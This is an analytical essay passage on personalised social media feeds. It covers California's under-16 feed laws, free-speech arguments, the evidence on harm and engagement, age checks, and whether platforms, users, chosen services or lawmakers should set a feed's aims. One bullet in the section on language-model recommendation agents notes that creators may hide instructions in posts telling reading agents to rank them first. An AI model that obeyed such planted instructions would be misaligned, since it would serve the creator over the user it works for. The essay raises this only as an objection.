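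The verdicts are limited evidence about feeds in general. The Los Angeles jury decided whether the apps' design had harmed one person, and it could have been right even if the same design leaves most teenagers unharmed. The case also concerned several features together, so the verdict doesn't show how much of the harm came from the ranking. A settlement shows even less, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

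### California's case and Meta's reply

California told the Ninth Circuit in October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", as quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who wrote AB 1709, argues that feeds built to hold attention often do so with highly stimulating or emotionally charged posts, and that young users are still developing the self-control to resist. Lowenthal also wants to shift responsibility from families to the companies that design the feeds. The Senate committee quotes a legislative analysis in which personalised feeds are the "biggest and most central" of the features that cause concern, ahead of notifications and visible likes.

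This argument is about more than children using their phones too much. A personalised feed can learn what each child finds hardest to stop looking at, whether that is quarrels, gossip or other girls' bodies. And because the ban covers everyone under 16, no family has to be the only one saying no.

Meta objects that AB 1709 applies to all children, no matter how little time they spend online or what their parents want. The alternatives it points to are its own two-hour limit and the choice it will give families over personalisation and autoplay. Rijo (2026), in *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*, notes that many of these alternatives come from the settlement California agreed with Meta in August. Even so, a court or a voter can fairly ask what the ban adds to them.

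Whether time limits are justified depends on which harm they are meant to prevent. They address lost sleep and lost hours more directly than a ban on personalised feeds would. But a two-hour limit still leaves enough time for a feed to lead a child to increasingly harmful videos, since two hours is enough for 240 videos of 30 seconds each.

In its complaint against SB 976, Meta (2025) argues partly that its feeds are its own speech, because "expressive choices" shape all of them. The Supreme Court had held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment can protect a platform's compilation of other people's posts, much as it protects a newspaper's choice of stories. The judge who refused to block SB 976 disagreed with Meta, and described a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned similarly in 2025, saying that an algorithm is more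 likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial decisions, and probably isn't expressive if it merely gives people what their behaviour suggests they want.

The mirror comparison is only partly right, because the predictions in a ranking formula reflect the user but the company chooses the weights. Meta would need to point to those choices to claim the ranking as its own editorial work. That would make it hard to tell parents that the feed only shows their children what they like.

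Meta also relies on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops courts and states from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Meta can coherently call a feed its own speech for one purpose and other people's for another, because publishers choose and arrange other people's words. The Senate committee answers that AB 1709 regulates the platform's own design, regardless of what any post says.

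### A teenager's right to find things

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that SB 976 violates teenagers' own right to receive speech (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). The law keeps them from using the tools that bring them other people's posts unless a parent agrees. This argument would hold even if feeds only reflected users' preferences and expressed nothing of the platform's own. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that a state may protect children from harm but has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

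Other groups say restrictions would most hurt young people who look for community online. The Trevor Project, which runs a crisis line for LGBTQ young people, told the Senate committee that those without support at home often go online to understand themselves and find somewhere to belong. It was objecting to the version of AB 1709 that banned accounts, but recommendations are one way these teenagers find each other. Chamber of Progress (2026), a technology industry group, argued to the Ninth Circuit that algorithms help young people find communities and information among the many posts online.

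California replies that everything stays available, because a teenager can still follow anyone and search for anything. The committee describes AB 1709 as a way for her to see the posts she wants without the features that exploit her. This reply is good for teenagers who know what they are looking for, but weaker for someone like Ellie House, the journalist who came to understand her sexuality partly through recommendations she would never have searched for.

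A personalized feed is somewhat like a librarian who recommends books based on what a child has borrowed. A child's right to read doesn't oblige a library to employ such a librarian, but a state that banned these recommendations would make reading harder for her and would need a good reason. The comparison is limited, however, because most librarians don't earn more the longer a child stays, while many companies that run feeds do.

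American courts are likely to ask for such a reason under a test called intermediate scrutiny. A rule passes if it serves a substantial public interest that the state would serve less well without it and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The committee thinks AB 1709 could pass this test. It notes that in November 2025 another appeals court lifted an order blocking a Florida law that bars children under 14 from platforms with addictive features.

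The two Californian laws burden teenagers differently. Under SB 976, a 15-year-old who thinks he is gay needs his parents' consent for a personalised feed. Because he is asking for the feed as a whole, he need not reveal what he hopes to find there, but parents who distrust the internet may refuse. AB 1709 denies him the feed even if they consent. Once he turns 16, only SB 976 applies, so he can have the feed with their consent.

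### Is personalisation what does the harm?

Much of the evidence before California's legislators concerns social media as a whole. The American Academy of Pediatrics cited a study by Nagata and colleagues (2025), which found that when preteens' use of social media rose, their depressive symptoms tended to rise afterwards. That order makes it less likely that depression alone drove the use. But something else, such as trouble at school, could have led to both, and the study didn't compare children who had personalised feeds with children who didn't. About one in five American teenagers say social media harms their mental health, but that figure doesn't separate the effects of ranking from those of bullying, comparison with other people's photographs, or lost sleep.

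The evidence is better for one step of California's argument, that personalised ranking makes people stay longer. Twitter's own experiments found this. Researchers also found that adults spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when given a chronological feed before the 2020 election. Children are probably no better than adults at leaving.

Longer use seems to worsen the average adult's mental health only slightly. In the experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram, the gains were only about 0.06 and 0.04 standard deviations (SD). Changing only the order of the posts could still help more than leaving, because people who leave a platform lose its benefits along with its harms. For example, if contact with friends on Instagram raised someone's mood by 0.10 SD and the ranking lowered it by 0.14 SD, leaving would improve their mood by only 0.04 SD, while a better ranking could improve it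 by 0.14 SD.

A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few. Suppose the feed makes 5% of teenagers worse off by 0.8 SD, a large effect, and doesn't affect the rest. The average harm is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 SD, about what the Instagram experiment found. The rabbit hole theory predicts this pattern, since a feed that narrows towards dance does little damage, while one that narrows towards self-starvation could do a great deal. If the theory is right, the case for a general ban depends on whether platforms can identify the children at risk and whether anyone would trust them to act on that information.

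A direct test would give some teenagers a personalised feed and others a chronological one, with the same time limit for both. The laws may soon create something close to this. From January 2027, a 15-year-old in California will have no personalised feed on Instagram, while a 15-year-old in another state that joined the settlement may still have one, and both will have the two-hour limit. If the Californians' mental health then improves relative to the others', the time limit alone can't explain the difference. The comparison will be imperfect because AB 1709 also bans autoplay and SB 976 may already have changed some Californian feeds, but it would still provide better evidence than legislators had when they voted.

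So far, there is fairly good evidence that personalisation lengthens use, but only indirect evidence, for the most part, that it harms minors in other ways. Nobody has shown that it is harmless either. Lawmakers often act without proof when children are involved, which is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm.

### What the rules cost

A platform can't treat children differently without knowing which users are children, so AB 1709 affects adults too. It bars platforms without an age verification system from giving anyone a personalised feed or autoplay. Where possible, platforms must rely on a signal from the device. A parent setting up a child's phone enters an age bracket, and the phone sends the bracket to the platform without the child's name. This is much less intrusive than showing a passport, but it depends on parents entering the right age.

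Where there is no signal, platforms need other ways to check age, and these make mistakes. Suppose that 8 in 100 users are under 16 and a check is wrong 5% of the time for every age group. It would restrict 7.6 of the children and 4.6 of the older users, so 38% of the restricted accounts would belong to people the law doesn't mean to restrict. Those users could lift the restriction only by proving their age. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar, objects on behalf of adults who can't or won't link an identity document to what they do online. EFF says that the bill, even as amended, threatens the privacy of all Californians. Rijo points out that Meta's lawsuit doesn't challenge the age-verification rule.

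Some children will get around age checks. Chamber of Progress told the committee that by March 2026 Australian regulators had reported that many under-16s still had accounts despite the country's ban. A rule that lets children keep their accounts gives them less reason to lie about their age, but a child who pretends to be 18 to get the better feed also loses every other protection meant for minors.

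The quality of the replacement therefore matters. Meta told the court that SB 976 would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Meta has an interest in saying so, but a child who follows few accounts will see little in a chronological feed, mostly from the accounts that post most often. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook it also contained fewer uncivil posts. If platforms instead show a single list of popular videos, every child will get what holds the average child's attention, which may be no better for her than personalized recommendations.

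Google argues in its lawsuit that AB 1709 would frustrate YouTube's efforts to give younger users "safe, responsible, and enriching experiences" (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). This argument has some merit when personalisation protects a child. If a girl has watched twenty dieting videos, a careful platform would show her something else, but SB 976's definition seems to forbid using her history to do so. A platform without personalised feeds would be less likely to show her twenty in a row, though she could still find them by searching for them or following accounts that post them. Platforms can also show fewer such videos to all minors, since the definition lets them use the fact that someone is a minor.

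### Protecting the child or distrusting the company?

Some of these measures would make sense no matter who ran the feed, while others make sense only because of the companies that run it now. We can tell them apart by asking whether each measure would still make sense if the company cared only about the children who used its feed.

| Measure | Would it still make sense? |
|---|---|
| Blocking the app at night | Yes, because any enjoyable app can keep a child awake |
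| Turning off autoplay | Yes, because it gives her a moment to decide |
| Counting requests for more than clicks | Yes, because her clicks are weak evidence of what she wants |
| Not recommending minors' videos to strangers | Yes, because the danger comes from the strangers |
| Requiring a parent's consent for a personalised feed | Partly, because parents have some claim to decide anyway |
| Banning personalised feeds | Hardly, because the company could use her data to teach her or to steer her away from harm |

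The ban therefore rests mainly on distrust. This is acceptable if the distrust is reasonable, and there are grounds for it. EPIC notes that the states' case against Meta drew heavily on internal research and messages showing that the company understood the risks of its designs to minors. Those are the accusers' claims, and because of the settlement, the Oakland court never ruled on them. But companies also earn more when children stay longer, and the first European audits could establish little about how the companies' rankings work. It is sensible to keep a product from children until someone else has checked it when parents can't check it themselves and the seller gains from its faults.

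California's ban is justified by distrust of companies, so it ought to give them a way to earn trust. The state could exempt a personalised feed once independent researchers had found that it left under-16s no worse off than a chronological one. It could also let platforms remember and follow a child's requests, and use her history to break up a run of harmful videos, since neither requires guessing what will keep her watching. Children would then lose much less under the ban. As it stands, it is a defensible precaution for a ten-year-old, who has little need of strangers' videos, but it is harder to defend when it stops a 15-year-old from getting the daily astronomy videos she has asked for with her parents' agreement.

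## Who should decide what a feed is for?

An adult can ask her feed for a daily astronomy video without anyone's permission, but the company that runs the feed decides how much her request counts. She could instead set the feed's aim herself or let a service she trusts set it. A legislature could also make part of the decision for all of them.

### The platform

The best argument for leaving the decision to the platform is that it deals with everyone the feed affects. *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, sorts these parties into four groups: users, who receive recommendations; providers, such as musicians or hotels, who supply the items; the "system", which stands for the company's own interests; and society, which includes people who may never use the service. A multi-stakeholder recommender system takes all four into account instead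 of only finding the item that best suits the user.

Their main example is Spotify, which, when they wrote, counted a track as played after 30 seconds and divided subscription money among artists by their share of all plays. Changing what counts as a play would therefore move money from some musicians to others, even if every listener heard the same songs.

Taking everyone into account requires some way of adding up their interests. Suppose a music app has to choose between a playlist of hits and one that mixes hits with songs by little-known artists:

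| | Hits | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners' average rating out of 10 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Income of little-known artists | £10,000 | £30,000 |
| Company's revenue | £100,000 | £95,000 |

The mixed playlist brings in £15,000 more overall than the hits, but its rating is 0.4 points lower. The hits are better only if a full rating point is worth more than £37,500, and the app has no data for working out what a point is worth.

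The app could avoid weighing one group's gains against another's losses by counting how many groups prefer each playlist. Listeners and the company prefer the hits and the artists prefer the mixture, so the hits win by two to one. But if the app counts folk and jazz musicians separately, the result is a tie. If it also counts society, on the ground that variety is good for musical culture, the mixture wins by three to two. A folk singer who uses the app is a listener, an artist and a member of society, so this method counts her three times.

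Milano and colleagues accept that interests overlap and are hard to compare, but reply that ranking for the user alone only hides the problem. Online shops often rank less popular products higher to sell more of their stock, even when their model predicts that the customer would prefer something else. A shop that claims to rank purely for its customers is still weighing its own interests against theirs without telling them.

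This reply shows that someone has to weigh these interests, but not that it should be the platform, which has a stake in the outcome. The knowledge that qualifies a company to decide for its users also helps it exploit them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, notes that platforms can run tests to learn how to keep people online longer and steer them towards choices that suit the platform.

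A company can answer that users will leave if it treats them badly. The risk of losing them restrains a music app, since listeners can find most of the same songs elsewhere. It restrains a social network much less, because a user's friends won't move with her.

### The user

A user knows better than anyone what she wants from a feed, and she lives with the results. But the controls available to her may not let her act on that knowledge.

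*Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that most large platforms offer a feed without recommendations, but usually in a side menu and never as the default. Users can make the "Following" feed their main one on the desktop versions of X and Threads. Elsewhere, users who prefer it may have to find it again at every visit.

Buttons for rejecting single items vary in how well they work. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for a healthier internet, reported on 22,722 YouTube users who had installed its browser extension. When they rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback, or none for a control group. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

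Liu, Wu and Resnick got a much better result in 2024 with automated YouTube accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic and then rejected that topic. Pressing "Not interested" cut videos on the topic from the home page by 88% on average. The accounts pressed the button far more persistently than most people would, which may explain much of the difference. In a survey by the same researchers, 44% of American users didn't know the button existed. So the button can work for people who know about it and keep pressing it, but that is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to see fewer quarrels.

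The experiments in which X users weighted Schwartz's nineteen values tested a more ambitious control. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues scored posts much as a platform does, but with a language model's rating from 0 to 6 for each value in place of predicted actions, and with weights between −1 and 1 that the user set:

score = Σ (user's weight for a value × post's rating for that value)

Suppose the nurse gives caring a weight of 1 and pleasure a weight of −0.5. A post about a colleague's retirement that rates 6 for caring and 2 for pleasure scores 6 − 1 = 5. A prank video that rates 0 for caring and 6 for pleasure scores −3 and goes to the bottom of the feed.

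The model's ratings were about as good as a person's. On 4,562 posts that several people had labelled, its ratings differed from the group's average by 0.95 points, while a typical individual's differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether people could see the effect of their values. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about what mattered to them. The researchers reordered posts from each person's own feed by one of that person's top values and showed the new feed, unlabeled, beside X's ordering. Participants correctly identified the reordered feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right about 90% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance when it was avoiding upsetting other people.

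In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could move only one, others up to five, and others all nineteen. Later, people who had moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had moved more. Finer control therefore made its effects harder to see. Some participants complained that the limit on sliders kept them from including values they cared about, while some who had all nineteen said there were too many.

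Recognising a feed is a low standard. Controls need to have a visible effect, but people can recognise a feed and still find it dull. The experiments didn't test whether participants would prefer their new feeds after a month, or bother to adjust them. The posts also all came from X's "For You" selection, which X had already chosen based on engagement, so users who set the weights at the last step still depended on the company for every earlier step.

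Even perfect controls would leave two problems. A user can't ask for what she doesn't know is missing, as with the nurse who gave up on Spanish before the brilliant teacher arrived. She also has authority only over her own good. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from the tweets people most wanted to see, the feeds still included attacks on the other side. Readers may be entitled to such feeds, but they can't decide for everyone else whether the effects on others are acceptable.

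### A service the user chooses

A user who doesn't want to adjust nineteen sliders could choose someone else to do it. An independent service would rank the posts that the platform supplies. The browser extensions used in the experiments on political hostility show that this is technically possible without the platform's help.

Bluesky builds the idea into its network by letting users subscribe to feeds that other people have made. Tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help them make their own. The operator of a custom feed chooses the posts and their order, and the Bluesky app displays them. A gardener might subscribe to one feed of plant photographs and another of posts by friends who rarely write.

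The main advantage of this arrangement is that users can leave a ranking without leaving the network. If the gardener's feed fills with advertisements for compost, she can easily drop it and keep all her friends. This gives the feed's operator a reason to treat her well. Facebook has much less reason to do so, because its users can't take their friends with them when they leave.

But an independent service needs money. If it relies on advertising, it will have as much incentive as the platform to hold users' attention, and if it charges a fee, many people will stay with the free default. Privacy is also a problem. Bluesky posts are public, but a service that ranked someone's Facebook feed would have to read posts her friends had shared with only a few people, and those friends never chose the service. It could rank only public posts, but then it would miss many of the posts she cares about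 most.

A public broadcaster could run one of these services. The BBC's charter commits it to inform, educate and entertain, and its income doesn't rise with each extra minute that someone watches. But it still needs large audiences to justify public funding, and governments influence its budget. It would also bring its own idea of what is good for people. That matters little if its feed is one of thirty, because anyone who dislikes it can choose another, but a government that made it the default would give the BBC's idea much more influence.

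In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue that current recommender systems damage the information environment through surveillance, concentrated power and weakened user agency. They propose replacing the ranking service with a language-model agent that works for one person and finds content matching the preferences that person has expressed. The nurse could tell her agent, "Find me something funny for twenty minutes, with nobody being humiliated, and then tell me to go to bed."

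The proposal removes one reason for surveillance. A system that predicts clicks needs records of what millions of people clicked on. An agent can read a video's transcript and compare it with the nurse's request, so it can start without knowing what she watched last year. It also acts on what she says she wants, including wishes about the whole session that no like or click could express.

There are several objections:

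- Reading is expensive. X's shortlist in 2025 had some 1,700 posts. At 50 words each, that is 85,000 words, the length of a novel, every time someone opens the feed. Agents could share the cost, because one reading of a post can serve everybody, but that requires a common service that someone has to run.
- The agent can choose only from what it can reach. A platform that earns money from its own feed has every reason to block it.
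- Creators will write for agents as they now write for rankings. Some will hide instructions in their posts, telling any agent that reads them to put the post first.
- The nurse may tell her agent things she would never tell a video app. If the company behind the agent sells advertisements, the agent could become a more intimate form of the surveillance it was meant to replace.
- An agent that always finds the right video may leave her worse at finding things herself, as McCord fears of choice engines.

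The most serious objection to methods like this seems to be the one about the agent's owner, because better technology won't remove it. An agent works for the user only if its maker gains nothing by steering her, so the case for agents depends on who pays for them. The other problems are partly matters of engineering and cost, except for access, which a law could require platforms to give.

### The law

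Lawmakers can require platforms to offer a choice without deciding what a feed should contain. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is "not based on profiling", as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs quotes it. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour.

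Like California's SB 976, Article 38 limits the data a feed may use but not its aim, so a feed that showed everyone the same list of the most replied-to posts would comply. The article also doesn't require platforms to make the non-profiled feed the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Meta appealed.

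Australia has gone further. The government published a draft law on 8 September 2026. According to the Prime Minister's *My feed, My Way* announcement, it would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users could opt in to recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. The choice would be for people over 16, because Australia already bars younger children from having accounts.

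Australia's parliament passed its online safety law on 25 November. Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (2026) reports that platforms must offer an easy-to-find switch that turns off algorithmic feeds. The wider law takes effect after a year, and the minister still has to make rules about which services must offer the choice and how. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that a default matters more than a tab, because a platform can have a good "Following" tab and still open on recommendations. The plan doesn't specify how platforms must order posts from followed accounts, so a user who opts out might still get a feed ranked for engagement, but drawn from fewer authors.

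According to Information Age, the government says this is neither opt-in nor opt-out, because the message will offer both options. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless people asked for them. Asking everyone is the "active choosing" that Sunstein considers mildly paternalistic, but one question takes little effort to answer. The rules will have to specify what happens to people who close the message without answering, and these people may be the majority.

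Critics worry most about the power the law gives the government. In *Social media laws*, Rintoul says the minister has sweeping powers to decide which services must comply. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the whole law "a blank check for political censorship" (quoted in ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). That charge concerns the duty to prevent harm, which could lead platforms to remove lawful posts. It is a weak objection to the choice of feed, because the user makes that choice and every post stays available. Taylor has also promised to repeal the law if his party wins in 2028. Voters can therefore reverse the minister's decisions, whereas they have no vote on how a platform weights its rankings.

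### Does satisfaction collapse without ranking?

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists in September that people who turn off recommendations get a worse app. He said that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed and satisfaction drops sharply, because posts from companies, brands and publishers take over.

Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that the law's supporters want people to spend less time on the platform, so Mosseri is presenting their goal as a warning. She adds that brands post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. Her reply about engagement is fair, but it doesn't answer the claim about satisfaction. Even if brands post so often because of ranking, a user who turns it off today still has to scroll past their posts.

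Independent experiments support Mosseri's claim that people engage less with a chronological feed. In experiments around the 2020 election, published in 2023, Guess and colleagues found that users given a chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram over three months. These drops are well short of half, but half was Mosseri's upper figure, and likes and comments may fall further than time spent. Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X in 2023 with nearly 5,000 Americans, published in 2026, and found that people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged over seven weeks.

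The evidence for a collapse in satisfaction is weaker. People in the Twitter audit only slightly preferred the ranked tweets, and those in the Bluesky experiment were content with a chronological feed. Instagram may be different, since its users follow many brands and rarely see everything their friends post. The company could settle the question by publishing its surveys.

Even if Mosseri is right about the average user, it doesn't follow that people shouldn't have the choice. Suppose that 20 users in 100 would be 2 points more satisfied with a chronological feed and the other 80 would be 3 points less satisfied. Moving everyone would lower average satisfaction by 2 points:

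(20 × 2 − 80 × 3) / 100 = −2

If people choose for themselves and choose correctly, only the 20 switch and the average rises by 0.4. Mosseri's claim is therefore an argument against imposing the chronological feed or making it the default, but a poor one against asking people which feed they want.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that turning the ranked feed on moved people's views on several political questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, towards conservative positions, but turning it off didn't move them back. One reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Similarly, if an Australian who has used Instagram for ten years now chooses to see only accounts she follows, past recommendations will have influenced that list more than they would a new user's.

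### When nobody can leave alone

Some problems would remain even if every user had a perfect switch. Bursztyn and colleagues showed this in a study of more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to stop using TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. Then they asked how much it would be worth to the student if the others stopped too. Some students had a chance of being held to their answers, which gave them a reason to be honest.

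| Average value to a student who uses the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | −$59 | −$47 |
| Everyone leaving together | +$28 | +$10 |

The second row suggests that the average user would pay to be rid of TikTok, although the first row alone would imply that it was worth $59 a month to its users. Much of the $59 reflects the harm of missing out while everyone else is there, which the app itself creates. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap.

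Individual choice can't get students out of this situation, because each student can choose only between staying and leaving by herself, and each one who stays makes leaving worse for the next. Better information wouldn't help, since nobody is making a mistake, and even an agent that served a student faithfully would tell her to stay.

Feeds could create a smaller trap of the same kind. If everyone at work talks about what was on "For You" last night, a person who turns it off misses part of the conversation. She also can't escape the effects of other people's feeds by changing her own, because politicians will still write for readers whose feeds rank insults highly. But Bursztyn and colleagues studied whole platforms, and nobody has yet measured how many people would turn off ranking if everyone else did.

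The study also doesn't show that a government should close TikTok. Suppose that 60 students in 100 would each pay $10 to be rid of an app and the other 40 would each lose $50. A majority would vote to close it, although the losses would total $2,000 and the gains only $600. The experiment found an average benefit in dollars from everyone leaving, but that average still treats a lonely student's loss as equal to a popular student's gain of the same size. A legislature has no formula for adding up these interests either, but it has a procedure that lets the losers argue, vote and try again. It can also choose something milder than closing a platform, such as changing the default feed for everyone at once, so that nobody has to go first.

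### Comparing the candidates

| Who decides | Knowledge | Motive | Accountability | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Vast records of behaviour, but little about people's aims | Earns more when people stay | Mainly to shareholders, and to regulators where the law allows | Hard on a social network, because friends stay behind |
| User | Knows her own aims, but not what the feed leaves out | Her own good, when impulse doesn't interfere | Bears the results herself, but answers to nobody for effects on others | Can change her mind at once |
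| Chosen service or agent | Depends on what the platform lets it read | Depends on who pays | To its subscribers, if they can tell when it fails them | Easy, if she keeps her friends when she switches |
| Law | General patterns, and nothing about the individual | The public interest, or the government's own | To courts and voters | Very hard, short of changing the law |

On these grounds, the user has the best claim to decide what her own feed is for. The platform knows more about her behaviour, but it can use that knowledge to serve an aim she has chosen. If she doesn't want to work out the details, she should be able to leave them to a service she can stop using. Platforms would have to give such services access, and few will do that unless the law requires it.

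The law is poorly suited to deciding what any one person should watch. It should guarantee that users can choose for themselves, address traps that no user can escape by acting alone, and protect people outside the feed, such as a doctor whose address someone posts. Under these rules, an adult who asks for an hour of arguments every night would get them, provided they harm nobody else.

Most people may never choose a feed, so somebody still has to pick their default. A platform will pick the feed that keeps them longest, and a minister may pick the one that is easiest to defend in parliament. It would be fairer to have a random sample of users try each feed for a month, ask which they want to keep, and make the more popular one the default for everyone who hasn't chosen. Those users would at least have tried both feeds before choosing, and the company's revenue wouldn't affect the result.
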